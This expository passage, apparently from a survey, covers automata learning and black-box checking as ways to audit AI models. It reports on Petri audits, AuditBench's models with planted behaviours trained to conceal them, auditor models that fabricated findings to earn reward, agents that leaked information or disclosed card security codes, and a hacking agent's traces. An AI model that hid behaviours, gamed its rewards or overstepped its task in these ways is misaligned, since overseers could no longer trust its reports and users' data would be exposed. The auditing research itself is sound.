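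Some methods that use fewer tests lose this wider guarantee. For a two-state turnstile, the SPYH-method produces five tests, which detect any fault in a machine with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty five-state turnstile that passes all five tests but responds wrongly to the sequence coin, push, coin, push. All its extra states are only one step away, so the W-method's suite for one extra state would catch the fault.

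For safety audits, a limit on distance from known states is probably easier to defend than a limit on the total number of states, but it does not help with a long trigger. If the hypothesis is "never grants", the state that grants after ten claims is ten messages away from the only state the auditor knows. Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often the faults of real systems fall within their fault domains. They cite experiments on a train speed monitor and an airbag controller in which W-method test suites found significantly more faults than random testing, even among faults that the guarantee did not cover.

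Knowledge about the system can make test suites smaller. In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) study systems that return only errors after the first one, as many network protocols do once a connection has closed. A tester can end each test at its first predicted error, and the suite remains complete for systems of this kind. In a toy version of the security protocol TLS, this shortens seven tests, and a single test is enough if the tester also knows exactly which sequences avoid errors. In their experiments, limited knowledge of this kind made learning about ten times faster, and strong knowledge sped it up considerably more.

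An auditor could use the same shortcut on a chatbot that locks a conversation after a policy violation. But if some unusual message reopened the conversation, the auditor would miss it, because no test in the shortened suite continues after the lock.

Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic automata, which may have several possible next states, and to weighted automata, which assign numbers to sequences instead of yes-or-no verdicts. These guarantees are all theorems about automata. To apply one to a large language model, an auditor would need a credible limit on how many states the model has or how far they are from the known states, and nobody has such a limit.

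### Directed search and Petri

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. In Angluin's terms, a red-teamer makes membership queries to try to refute the hypothesis "the model never does this". A successful attack is as good as a counterexample from a perfect teacher, since anyone can inspect the transcript and, if the model's answers are repeatable, repeat the attack.

AI developers now automate much of this search. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model audits another. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario or behaviour to investigate. The auditor model plans an approach, then plays the user and simulates the tools and documents that the audited model sees. It can also roll a conversation back and continue differently, so it can try several follow-up tests on one history. A third model,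 the judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In one group of scenarios, models working as agents inside fictional companies came across evidence of wrongdoing, and some tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. These cases are counterexamples to the assumption that the models would disclose company information only over serious harm.

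The results are harder to interpret when Petri finds little. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, producing 362 transcripts per audited model, and three judges scored every transcript. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could plausibly elicit a behaviour. In PAC terms, the seeds and the auditor model define a distribution, but nobody has matched it to real use.

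Comparisons seem to work, at least for large differences. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) applied Petri to safety-trained models and to versions of the same models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With reliable combinations of auditor and judge, Petri's score for "concerning" behaviour separated the two groups almost perfectly.

Small changes to the search can alter what it finds. For version 2.0, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, partly by placing opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation and among mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had overlooked the opportunity. A clean transcript from such a model shows only that it never reached the decision the auditor wanted to test. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports that the behaviour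 an automated auditor elicits can depend on the context the auditor receives.

Developers now use such audits to help assess their models. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed evaluations and monitoring.

### How often auditing agents succeed

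To find out how much evidence a failed search provides, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

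The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using either a milder or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger method.

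An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one of the ten correct. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| chat and summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
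| chat and many varied openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| chat and many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| chat and many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three rows, a helper model generated the varied prompts and returned all the results at once. When the agent had to use the same techniques by itself, it succeeded no more often than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

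How the researchers trained the model mattered even more. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger one. On that hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

The agent's task was harder than an equivalence query in one respect, because the agent had to work out which behaviour to look for, whereas an auditor who tests "never grants" already knows. But it was also easier, because the agent knew that a behaviour was there and could make ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

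A directed search can sometimes find a trigger quickly, as it did with the model that praises Anthropic staff. The agent rarely identified the behaviour in ordinary chat, because the model treats everyone else normally. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, since it had learned from conversations with such users. The agent tried those introductions and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This worked because training had left traces of the trigger in the model's outputs, and other triggers may not leave any.

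### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A search for a counterexample can fail because none exists, or because the auditor never tried the right kind of input. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which few of AuditBench's planted behaviours involve. Agents that read the Petri summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions as agents with ordinary chat, and often asked about themes from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

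An auditor can also see the behaviour and fail to recognise it. One AuditBench model becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery and gave the wrong answer. A learner cannot misread a teacher's counterexample in this way, because the teacher identifies it as an input on which the hypothesis is wrong.

A clean result is more reassuring the more often the search detects hidden behaviours. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model hides a certain behaviour, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search detects 58% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability to about 10%. If it detects 22%, as on AuditBench's hardest models, the probability falls only to about 16%. If a truthful teacher could confirm that the behaviour was absent, the probability would fall to zero.

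Repeating the search helps less than it would if runs were independent, because runs by the same agent tend to miss the same behaviours. Ten independent runs, each with a 22% chance of success, would all miss the behaviour only 8% of the time. With ordinary chat, however, AuditBench's agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one of the models. More runs of the same kind would mostly find the first behaviour again, so a different technique is likely to add more. Two of the assisted techniques in the table each identified the opposition to regulation in 15 of 16 runs.

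Audits work better when the model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Five models is a small sample, but the result makes a clean audit much stronger evidence against open sabotage than against concealed behaviour.

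Auditing agents are also improving. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models with planted behaviours, and it came to match the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their tests. At first they rewarded the auditor for alarming transcripts or correct detections, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. To keep false alarms rare, they had to compare investigations in pairs and include models with nothing to find. If an auditor was trained without these precautions, even the counterexamples it reports need checking.

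The success rates are an uncertain guide to real audits, because an agent may miss a behaviour that barely appears through no fault of its own. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their stated behaviour when given prompts that should trigger it. This finding bears only indirectly on the main AuditBench results, because the comparison model was Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the Llama model behind those results.

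The opposite error, trusting a clean result too much, may matter more. An auditor could make this error by applying AuditBench's success rates to an ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small and interpretable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

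## What happened when trained networks were queried this way?

Since 2018, researchers have used L\* and related algorithms to extract automata from trained neural networks. Most of the networks in experiments up to 2024 were tiny and had learned artificial languages, so these experiments are outdated as evidence about AI capabilities. They still help in judging audits, because the researchers knew which rule each network was supposed to follow and could check both the network and the extracted automaton against it. Newer work covers language models and agents, for which nobody has such a rule.

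### Recurrent networks as teachers

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state vector, after each symbol. A classifier then turns the final state vector into a yes or a no. The network therefore works much like an automaton, except that its state vector can take a practically unlimited number of values.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used trained recurrent networks as the teacher for L\*. As far as they knew, nobody had applied exact learning to such networks before. Membership queries were simple because their program could run any sequence through the network and check whether the network accepted it. For equivalence queries, they divided the space of possible state vectors into regions and treated each region as a single state. This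 gave them a second automaton, which approximated the network's internal workings, to compare with the hypothesis from L\*.

The program explores the two automata in parallel, starting with the shortest sequences, and looks for two kinds of conflict.

- The network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a sequence. The sequence is then a counterexample, and the program returns it to L\*.

- Two sequences lead to the same region but to different states of the hypothesis. The program then finds a follow-up test that separates those two states, and runs both sequences with that test on the network. If the network contradicts the hypothesis, the program has found a counterexample. If the network agrees with the hypothesis, the region was too large, and the program splits it.

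Suppose the network is meant to behave like the assistant that grants a request after two claims in a row. The histories *a* and *b* fall into the same region, but the hypothesis puts them in different states because it predicts yes for *aa* and no for *ba*. The program runs both sequences. If the network gives both predicted answers, *a* and *b* belong in different regions. If it refuses *aa*, the hypothesis is wrong.

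The program checks every counterexample on the network before returning it, so each state of the extracted automaton reflects a real difference between the network's answers. But the program can still approve a wrong hypothesis because, as Weiss and colleagues point out, agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. The method also requires the network's internal activations, so an auditor with only black-box access could not use it.

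The method recovered and approved the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata with five or ten states. Within a limit of 30 seconds, the method recovered and approved the exact target for 36 of them. In one of the other cases, it made an error that Angluin's teacher must never make, approving a two-state automaton that did not match the network well. That network had been trained on a five-state language.

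### Errors behind a perfect test score

The harder test used balanced parentheses, with an alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets. A sequence belongs to the language if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so L\* can at best learn the rule up to some depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to 100% accuracy on about 44,600 sequences with up to 11 levels of nesting. They ran L\* for 400 seconds on each network, once with the region search and once with random sampling in place of equivalence queries.

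| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement with the network on its training sequences | Nesting depth learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | region search | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random sampling | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | region search | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random sampling | 94.19% | 3 |

Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to L\*'s hypothesis. The region search found each one within about 15 seconds, and most contained only brackets, such as "((()))". On the GRU, random sampling found "))" at once and "(()i)ma" after another 33 seconds, then no others. Random sequences over 28 symbols almost never contain deep, correctly closed nesting, so random sampling rarely finds the inputs on which a shallow hypothesis fails.

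Near the end of the GRU run, the region search found a sequence with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. The network had made no mistakes on its training set, and random sampling found no such error.

An LSTM trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses had a similar flaw. It classified all 40,000 training sequences and all 2,000 test sequences correctly, but the region search found in 1.6 seconds that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The network also accepted "2hs.net" and "5x.nem". In 400 seconds, random sampling found no counterexample beyond the valid address the researchers had supplied at the start.

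The test sequences came from the same source as the training sequences, a program that generated valid addresses and slightly altered copies of them. A perfect score was therefore evidence only about inputs of that kind. Weiss and colleagues found such errors "annoyingly frequent" in networks with perfect scores on large test sets, and advised extreme caution about evidence from test sets.

An auditor who stops once the hypothesis matches the specification can miss errors in the network, as a third network shows. It was trained to accept sequences that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them, and it too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed exactly the automaton for this rule. The automaton did not pass the region search, which found after another 85 seconds that the network accepted "aca11", a sequence with no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By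 the end of the 400 seconds, the hypothesis had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of sampled sequences, but it had still not passed the search.

The method failed to describe the e-mail network's behaviour. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance, and the program ran out of time while refining it. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network had learned. The errors found during the run, such as "25.net", were still valid counterexamples.

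### One-layer transformers

Unlike recurrent networks, transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have no state vector that they update symbol by symbol, because at each position they can draw on the whole sequence so far. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted the region search by using the activations just before the transformer's output layer in place of the state vector. They extracted Moore machines, which are automata that attach a label of any kind to each state instead of only "accept" or "reject".

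Their transformers had a single layer and an internal width of 16, which is very small by current standards. They trained each one on 10,000 sequences of 32 symbols to predict the state of a known automaton, and tested it on sequences of 100 symbols. They repeated every experiment three times and limited the extraction to 30 seconds. The accuracy figures below are averages over the last ten positions of the test sequences.

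| Language over the symbols 0 and 1 | Transformer's accuracy | Runs that extracted the intended machine |
|---|---|---|
| only ones | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| starts with a one | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| steps left and right on a line of two squares | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| the same with three squares | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| balanced pairs, nested to depth 1 | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| balanced pairs, nested to depth 2 | 100% | 3 of 3 |
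| odd number of ones (Parity) | 45.8% | 2 of 3 |

The transformers in the last row did not learn Parity as a general rule, and on average made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. But in two of three runs, the method extracted the correct two-state machine for Parity and approved it in under a quarter of a second. The search starts with the shortest sequences, which the transformers answer correctly, and it stopped before reaching the lengths at which they fail. On the long test sequences, the extracted machines matched the transformers' answers only 49.6% of the time, about as often as guessing between two states would.

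In those two runs, an auditor would have received a clean description of the intended behaviour, even though the model does something else. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that the method is faithful when the transformer has learned its language. An auditor cannot rely on that condition, because the audit usually has to establish whether the model has learned the intended rule.

The method was more informative about transformers trained only on positive examples (sequences that belong to the language). Many automata have a rejecting state that no further input can leave, such as the one reached by a 0 in the language of only ones. Positive examples never pass through this state, so the transformers had no chance to learn it. On mixed test sequences, those trained on "only ones" got all of the last ten positions wrong. The extracted machine lacked the rejecting state and predicted all of the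 transformers' answers, including the mistakes, so an auditor could see from it both how the transformers behaved and why.

Adriaensen and Maene also showed that a network that has learned the wrong language can get a perfect score on a common measure, sequence accuracy. For this measure, the network predicts at each position which symbols may come next. A sequence counts as accepted if the network allowed every symbol in it and allowed it to end where it does. Once the network has forbidden a symbol in the sequence, its later predictions cannot change the result.

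In the walk on two squares, a step past the edge leaves the walker in place, but in balanced pairs of depth 1, the corresponding symbol is an error that nothing later can repair. A network that had learned the walk's states, with the right labels for legal next symbols, would treat the rest of the sequence as if the error had not happened. Its sequence accuracy on balanced pairs would still be 100%, because the score ignores everything after the first illegal symbol. A safety test that ends each session at the first refusal would likewise miss anything the system does wrong after that refusal.

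### Probabilistic automata from GPT-2

For any text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so an auditor can get more than a yes or a no. A probabilistic automaton describes this behaviour by giving each state a probability for each next symbol and a probability of stopping. L\* can learn such automata if each cell of the observation table holds a list of probabilities, but the learner then needs a rule for when to treat two lists as equal. If the lists had to match exactly, almost every sequence of tokens would get its own state.

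If two lists count as equal when all their probabilities differ by no more than some tolerance, the histories have no unique division into states, as Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) explain in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*. With a tolerance of 0.1, a probability of 0.4 matches 0.5, and 0.5 matches 0.6, but 0.4 does not match 0.6. The result therefore depends on arbitrary choices about how to group the histories.

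Their alternative is to sort the lists into fixed classes. The auditor can divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and treat two lists as equal if every symbol's probability falls into the same interval in both, or can compare only which symbols are the most likely. Two histories then share a state if their lists are in the same class after every possible continuation, which is the Myhill–Nerode rule with classes in place of verdicts. If this produces finitely many states, a generalised version of L\* is certain to find them. However, two nearly identical probabilities, such as 0.499 and 0.501, can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and create a meaningless distinction.

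A full language model has too many tokens and too many possible texts for this method, so Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning*, restricted what the model could generate. They combined GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with a small automaton that allows only certain symbols at each step. In some experiments, they also kept only the most likely options. They designed their algorithm not to query sequences that these restrictions rule out. Nobody could answer equivalence queries about GPT-2, so they tested each hypothesis on sequences generated by random walks through that hypothesis.

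In one experiment, researchers had GPT-2 complete "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and kept the two most likely choices. They ran the experiment with two settings of the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. "Medicine" is one token when each word has a space in front of it, and three ("med", "ic" and "ine") when it doesn't.

| Sentence | With the space | Without the space |
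|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

Engineering appears only for the man when the space is included, and only for the woman when it is left out. An auditor who asked whether GPT-2 associates engineering with men could therefore get opposite answers from the same model, depending on a tokenizer setting used when turning symbols into text. Both automata are correct, since each describes the model together with its tokenizer setting.

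A second experiment tested how closely a learned automaton reproduces GPT-2's probabilities. Carrasco and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1 from GPT-2, restricted to single-digit tokens, and another 10,000 from the automaton. Standard statistical tests found no difference between the two samples. When they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, a coarse comparison by first digit still found no difference, but finer tests found clear differences, so the approximation was limited even on a task as narrow as writing numbers.

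### Low logit rank

Finite automata may be the wrong hypothesis class for a language model. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) instead use a class that allows infinitely many states but restricts how they relate to one another. They describe their theorem as the first complete learning guarantee for distributions that plausibly capture modern language models.

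In the setting Golowich and colleagues study, the auditor uses logit queries, in which she submits any sequence of tokens and receives the log probability of every possible next token. They note that many commercial interfaces support such queries. A logit query returns far more information than a membership query, which returns a single bit.

The learner must be able to choose the sequences. Golowich and colleagues point out that even very simple models in their class can encode noisy parity, a problem researchers widely believe to be intractable for a learner who sees only random samples of the model's text.

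The answers fill a table much like the one L\* keeps. It has a row for each history *h*, and a column for each pair of a continuation *f* and a next token *z*. If M(*z* | *hf*) is the probability of *z* after *h* followed by *f*, the entry is

L(*h*, (*f*, *z*)) = log M(*z* | *hf*) − the average of log M(*y* | *hf*) over all tokens *y*

After the average is subtracted, the values are called logits. A model has logit rank *d* if the rows for *d* histories are enough to build every row as a weighted sum, however many histories and continuations the table covers. An observation table for an automaton with *n* states has at most *n* different rows, but the table for a model with logit rank *d* can have an unlimited number, because its rows are weighted sums of *d* rows rather than copies of them.

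A model of this kind amounts to a machine whose state is a list of *d* numbers. For each token, the machine multiplies the list by a matrix specific to that token and position. It uses another matrix to turn the list into the logits for the next token.

The learning algorithm for this class resembles L\* in outline.

1. The learner samples histories from the model, selects a set whose rows can represent the others, and queries their logits on a list of continuations.

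2. It draws fresh texts from the model and uses the selected rows to predict the logits at every position in them.

3. It samples further continuations of these texts and compares its predictions with the model's real logits. If they disagree, it adds the offending continuation to its list and starts again.

4. When all the checks pass, it stops and uses the selected rows to generate text of its own.

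Step 3 replaces the equivalence query, and a failed check serves as a counterexample that adds a column. In L\*, the number of states limits how often this can happen. Here the limit depends on the dimension *d* of the space, because each failure reveals a direction that the earlier continuations missed. This can happen only on the order of *d* times for each position in the text, up to logarithmic factors.

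The learner also faces a problem that does not arise in L\*. If it updated the weights of its mixtures from one token to the next, the weights could grow exponentially with the length of the text. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by solving for the weights at all positions together, with a fixed limit on their size.

Real models have low logit rank only approximately, so the theorem allows for an average error ε in the table. Under the theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a distribution whose total variation distance from the model's is roughly polynomial in ε, *d*, the number of tokens and the length of the text. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of texts.

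This guarantee is about averages, like the PAC guarantee. If the distance is 1%, the learned copy may omit any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1% of texts. That percentage is also measured over texts the model itself tends to write, whereas in deployment users write the prompts. The copy could therefore omit a trigger phrase that the model would almost never produce on its own.

To see whether real models fit the assumption, Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo2-1b, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They generated 4,000 histories and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, built the table and approximated it with tables of rank *d* between 5 and 500. The average error fell roughly in proportion to *d*^(−0.1). The error was nearly the same for tables with a half or a quarter of the entries, which suggests that the pattern would also hold for much larger tables.

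The proof requires the error to fall much faster, as 1/*d*^*C* for a sufficiently large constant *C*. The measured exponent is only about 0.1, so the theorem as it stands does not cover the model Golowich and colleagues measured. At that rate, increasing the rank from 5 to 500 reduces the error by just 37%, and halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank, compared with twice the rank if the exponent were 1. They describe their assumption as matching the observations "up to the exponent", but the exponent determines whether the method is practical.

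They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000 and produced readable but faulty text, such as "One day was a little girl". Earlier theoretical models of language could not do this well, but the copy is still far from one that an auditor could inspect in place of the original.

### Agents

In 2026, researchers studying AI agents mostly learned from recordings. *Automata from Agent Traces* gives the most explicit reason for avoiding L\*: the algorithm needs negative examples or an oracle, and people who analyse recordings have neither. A recording shows what an agent did but cannot establish that the agent would not do something else. The paper also cites a 1967 result by E. M. Gold, which implies that positive examples alone are not enough, in general, to identify an unknown automaton.

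They therefore chose an easier goal. They sorted every message and tool call into one of 6 to 42 activities and recorded which activity directly followed which. Each automaton has a starting state and one state per activity, so the automata for the twelve datasets have 7 to 43 states. Each took less than a second to build. A more traditional algorithm that learns from recordings had built more than 59,000 states for one dataset of software-repair runs when it ran out of time.

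An automaton of this kind stores only the last activity. One built from recordings of the two-claims assistant would show that a claim sometimes leads to a refusal and sometimes to a grant, but it could not show that the second consecutive claim makes the difference. Learning with L\* revealed this with 11 membership queries.

The method also deletes any transition that occurs only once in the recordings, unless nothing else follows the same activity. This removes accidental digressions, which is sensible for predicting ordinary behaviour. In a safety audit, though, the most important entry in the data might be the single run in which an agent read a file and then e-mailed it to a stranger.

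The number of recordings needed also depends on how rare the relevant transitions are. The software-repair agent's automaton has 51 transitions. If each occurs in at least 1% of runs, about 693 independent recordings are enough to capture all of them with 95% probability. If the rarest occurred in one run in 10,000, the same formula would give about 69,000.

These automata did well at what they were designed for. Features derived from them predicted which runs would fail, with scores of up to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a set of customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from the runs of four language models could replay the runs of all four. The researchers infer that a model's tools, tasks and instructions shape the pattern of its activities more than the model itself does. If so, an auditor could learn little from the structure of such an automaton about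 whether one model is more dangerous than another, although the frequencies of its transitions might help.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also learned from recordings of their hacking agent, but used an algorithm that can separate histories ending in the same activity if what follows them differs statistically. To test whether the resulting automata held useful information, the researchers used them to give step-by-step hints to a much smaller language model. The smaller model gained administrator rights in 23 of 60 runs with hints and 1 of 60 without. The automata had evidently captured how the larger model succeeds, but the experiment did not test whether they would reveal its rare behaviors.

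An auditor may instead want a model of correct behaviour to check new runs against. In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) build one from 2 to 10 recordings of successful runs. They merge the recordings into a graph and keep only the steps that lie on every path to success. A new run passes if it contains these steps in the right order. In a small trial, a model built from three recordings classified the other 25 runs correctly, including all 14 failures, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were 82% accurate.

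The check allows extra steps because a loading screen or a detour is usually harmless. It would therefore also pass an agent that completed every required step but did something forbidden along the way.

An auditor who can start new sessions instead of relying on recordings can choose the inputs and get an answer to any membership query, so the objection about missing negative examples no longer applies. The auditor still has nobody to answer equivalence queries, and has to pay for every session. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) work under these conditions in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*. Their system, AgentEval, tests customer-service agents through the chat window alone and can reset them to a fresh session. Because their budget is limited, they aim for "effective testing rather than exhaustive learning".

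AgentEval first has a language model explore the agent by conversing with it and choosing what to try next, usually for 12 sessions of at most six turns. AgentEval then labels the agent's replies with activities such as "request confirmation" and draws a graph of which activity followed which. One graph of an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 transitions. Twelve sessions of six turns contain at most 60 transitions, so AgentEval can have seen most of the 54 only once.

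L\* would need far more queries. For an automaton with 46 states and 20 types of user message, the bound with Rivest and Schapire's search is about 44,000 membership queries, compared with at most 72 messages in AgentEval's exploration. But L\* would establish that its states really differ, which AgentEval's graph does not. In the graph, two conversations that end in "request confirmation" share a node even if the agent would treat the next message differently.

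AgentEval uses the graph to choose where to test an agent. For each activity, it writes tests that replay the conversation up to that point and then disrupt it, for instance by asking for an action before the agent has checked the customer's identity. Lin and colleagues ran up to 50 tests on each of four agents and repeated the experiment five times. The tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checkpoints per agent. Tests written from the conversations alone, without the graph, covered between 0.6 and 9.6 fewer.

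Some of the faults were serious. The airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking at the customer's request without asking for confirmation, and when the customer changed their mind in the next message, it was too late. When a customer gave the wrong details for a replacement debit card, the banking agent revealed the correct ones, including the security code.

Across all the disturbed conversations, a language model that judged the transcripts and a second one with access to the agent's source code agreed on 81 faults. The researchers checked these by hand and could confirm only 43, so agreement between the two models could not replace the truthful teacher in Angluin's game.

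## Can an auditor settle one safety question without learning everything?

L\* produces a complete description of a behaviour, but most safety questions don't require one. An auditor may want to check a single property, such as whether the model ever discloses a record to the wrong person, or estimate a single number, such as how often it does. She can often do either while knowing little about the rest of the model's behaviour.

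Suppose an assistant handles ten types of request, numbered 1 to 10 from least to most sensitive. The auditor knows that it treats all requests of one type alike, and that it grants every type up to some cutoff and refuses the rest. The cutoff can be any whole number from 0 to 10, so the hypothesis class has 11 members. The auditor can check whether the assistant refuses types 8, 9 and 10 with one query about type 8. If the assistant refuses, the cutoff is between 0 and 7. That leaves eight hypotheses, but the assistant refuses types 8 to 10 under all of them, so the auditor doesn't need to find out which one is true.

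To estimate what share of types the assistant grants, with an error of at most ten percentage points, the auditor has to narrow the class to three neighbouring cutoffs and report the middle one. This takes two queries, whereas finding the exact cutoff can take four.

The auditor can use fewer queries here because it knows that there is a cutoff. If the assistant might grant any combination of types, the class has 1,024 members and every goal takes more queries.

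| Goal | Queries at most, with a cutoff | Queries at most, without one |
|---|---|---|
| check whether the assistant refuses types 8 to 10 | 1 | 3 |
| estimate the share of types granted, to within 10 points | 2 | 8 |
| learn the whole behaviour | 4 | 10 |

If the auditor assumes a cutoff that doesn't exist, a refusal of type 8 is no evidence about types 9 and 10.

### Black-box checking

A model checker is a program that searches a known automaton for any behaviour that breaks a given rule. Nobody has such an automaton for a black box, so in *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) proposed running the model checker on each hypothesis that L\* produces as it learns.

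1. L\* builds a hypothesis from membership queries.
2. The model checker searches the hypothesis for a sequence that breaks the rule.
3. If it finds one, the auditor runs that sequence on the real system. If the system breaks the rule too, she has found a violation and can stop. If the system departs from the prediction, the sequence is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to improve the hypothesis.
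4. If the model checker finds nothing, the auditor looks for a counterexample by conformance testing.

In an invented example, an assistant must never disclose a customer's record until the caller has verified that they are that customer. The auditor uses three types of message, in which the caller passes the identity check (*v*), switches to another customer's account (*c*), or asks for a record (*r*). A verified caller has to ask twice, because the assistant responds to the first request by asking which record they want.

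Using the version of L\* for Mealy machines, the auditor obtains this hypothesis after 21 short sessions:

| State | After *v* | After *c* | After *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | go to 1 | stay in 0 | ask for identification, stay in 0 |
| 1 | stay in 1 | stay in 1 | ask which record, go to 2 |
| 2 | go to 1 | go to 1 | disclose the record, go to 1 |

L\* put the histories *v* and *v, c* in the same state because the assistant gave the same reply after both, whichever message came next. The auditor has not yet tried sending two more messages after *v, c*.

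The model checker runs the hypothesis alongside a second small automaton that tracks whether the caller has verified their identity for the current account. It searches the six possible pairs of states and finds a violation.

| Message | State of the hypothesis | Verified for this account? | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* | 1 | yes | confirm |
| *c* | 1 | no | confirm |
| *r* | 2 | no | ask which record |
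| *r* | 1 | no | disclose the record |

The auditor now sends *v, c, r, r* in a fresh session, which she would have had no reason to try without the hypothesis's prediction. If the assistant discloses the second customer's record, it has broken the rule, and it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis is right about anything else. If the assistant asks for identification at the last step, the prediction was wrong. The test *r, r* then separates *v* from *v, c*, and L\* splits state 1.

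Peled and colleagues assume, in addition to what L\* requires, that the system has at most a known number of states, *N*. If the system actually has *n* states and breaks the rule, the auditor's work grows exponentially with *n* in the worst case. If it obeys the rule, the auditor must also rule out every larger automaton up to *N* states, and the work of this conformance testing grows exponentially with *N* − *n*.

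The worst cases are systems like the secret-password automaton, where only one combination of inputs leads to a violation. Peled and colleagues call these cases pathological and prove that, for almost all randomly wired machines, a test of polynomial length finds any error that exists. This result offers a safety auditor limited reassurance, because a deliberately planted trigger is much more like a secret password than like random wiring.

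### How quickly it finds violations

Engineers usually learn the full automaton first and run the model checker only at the end. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compared this practice with black-box checking, which runs the model checker on every hypothesis during learning. They used 77 automata that earlier researchers had obtained from network software, Bluetooth chips and industrial controllers. Where full learning was feasible, black-box checking found violations with, on average, 3.4% of the queries that full learning needed.

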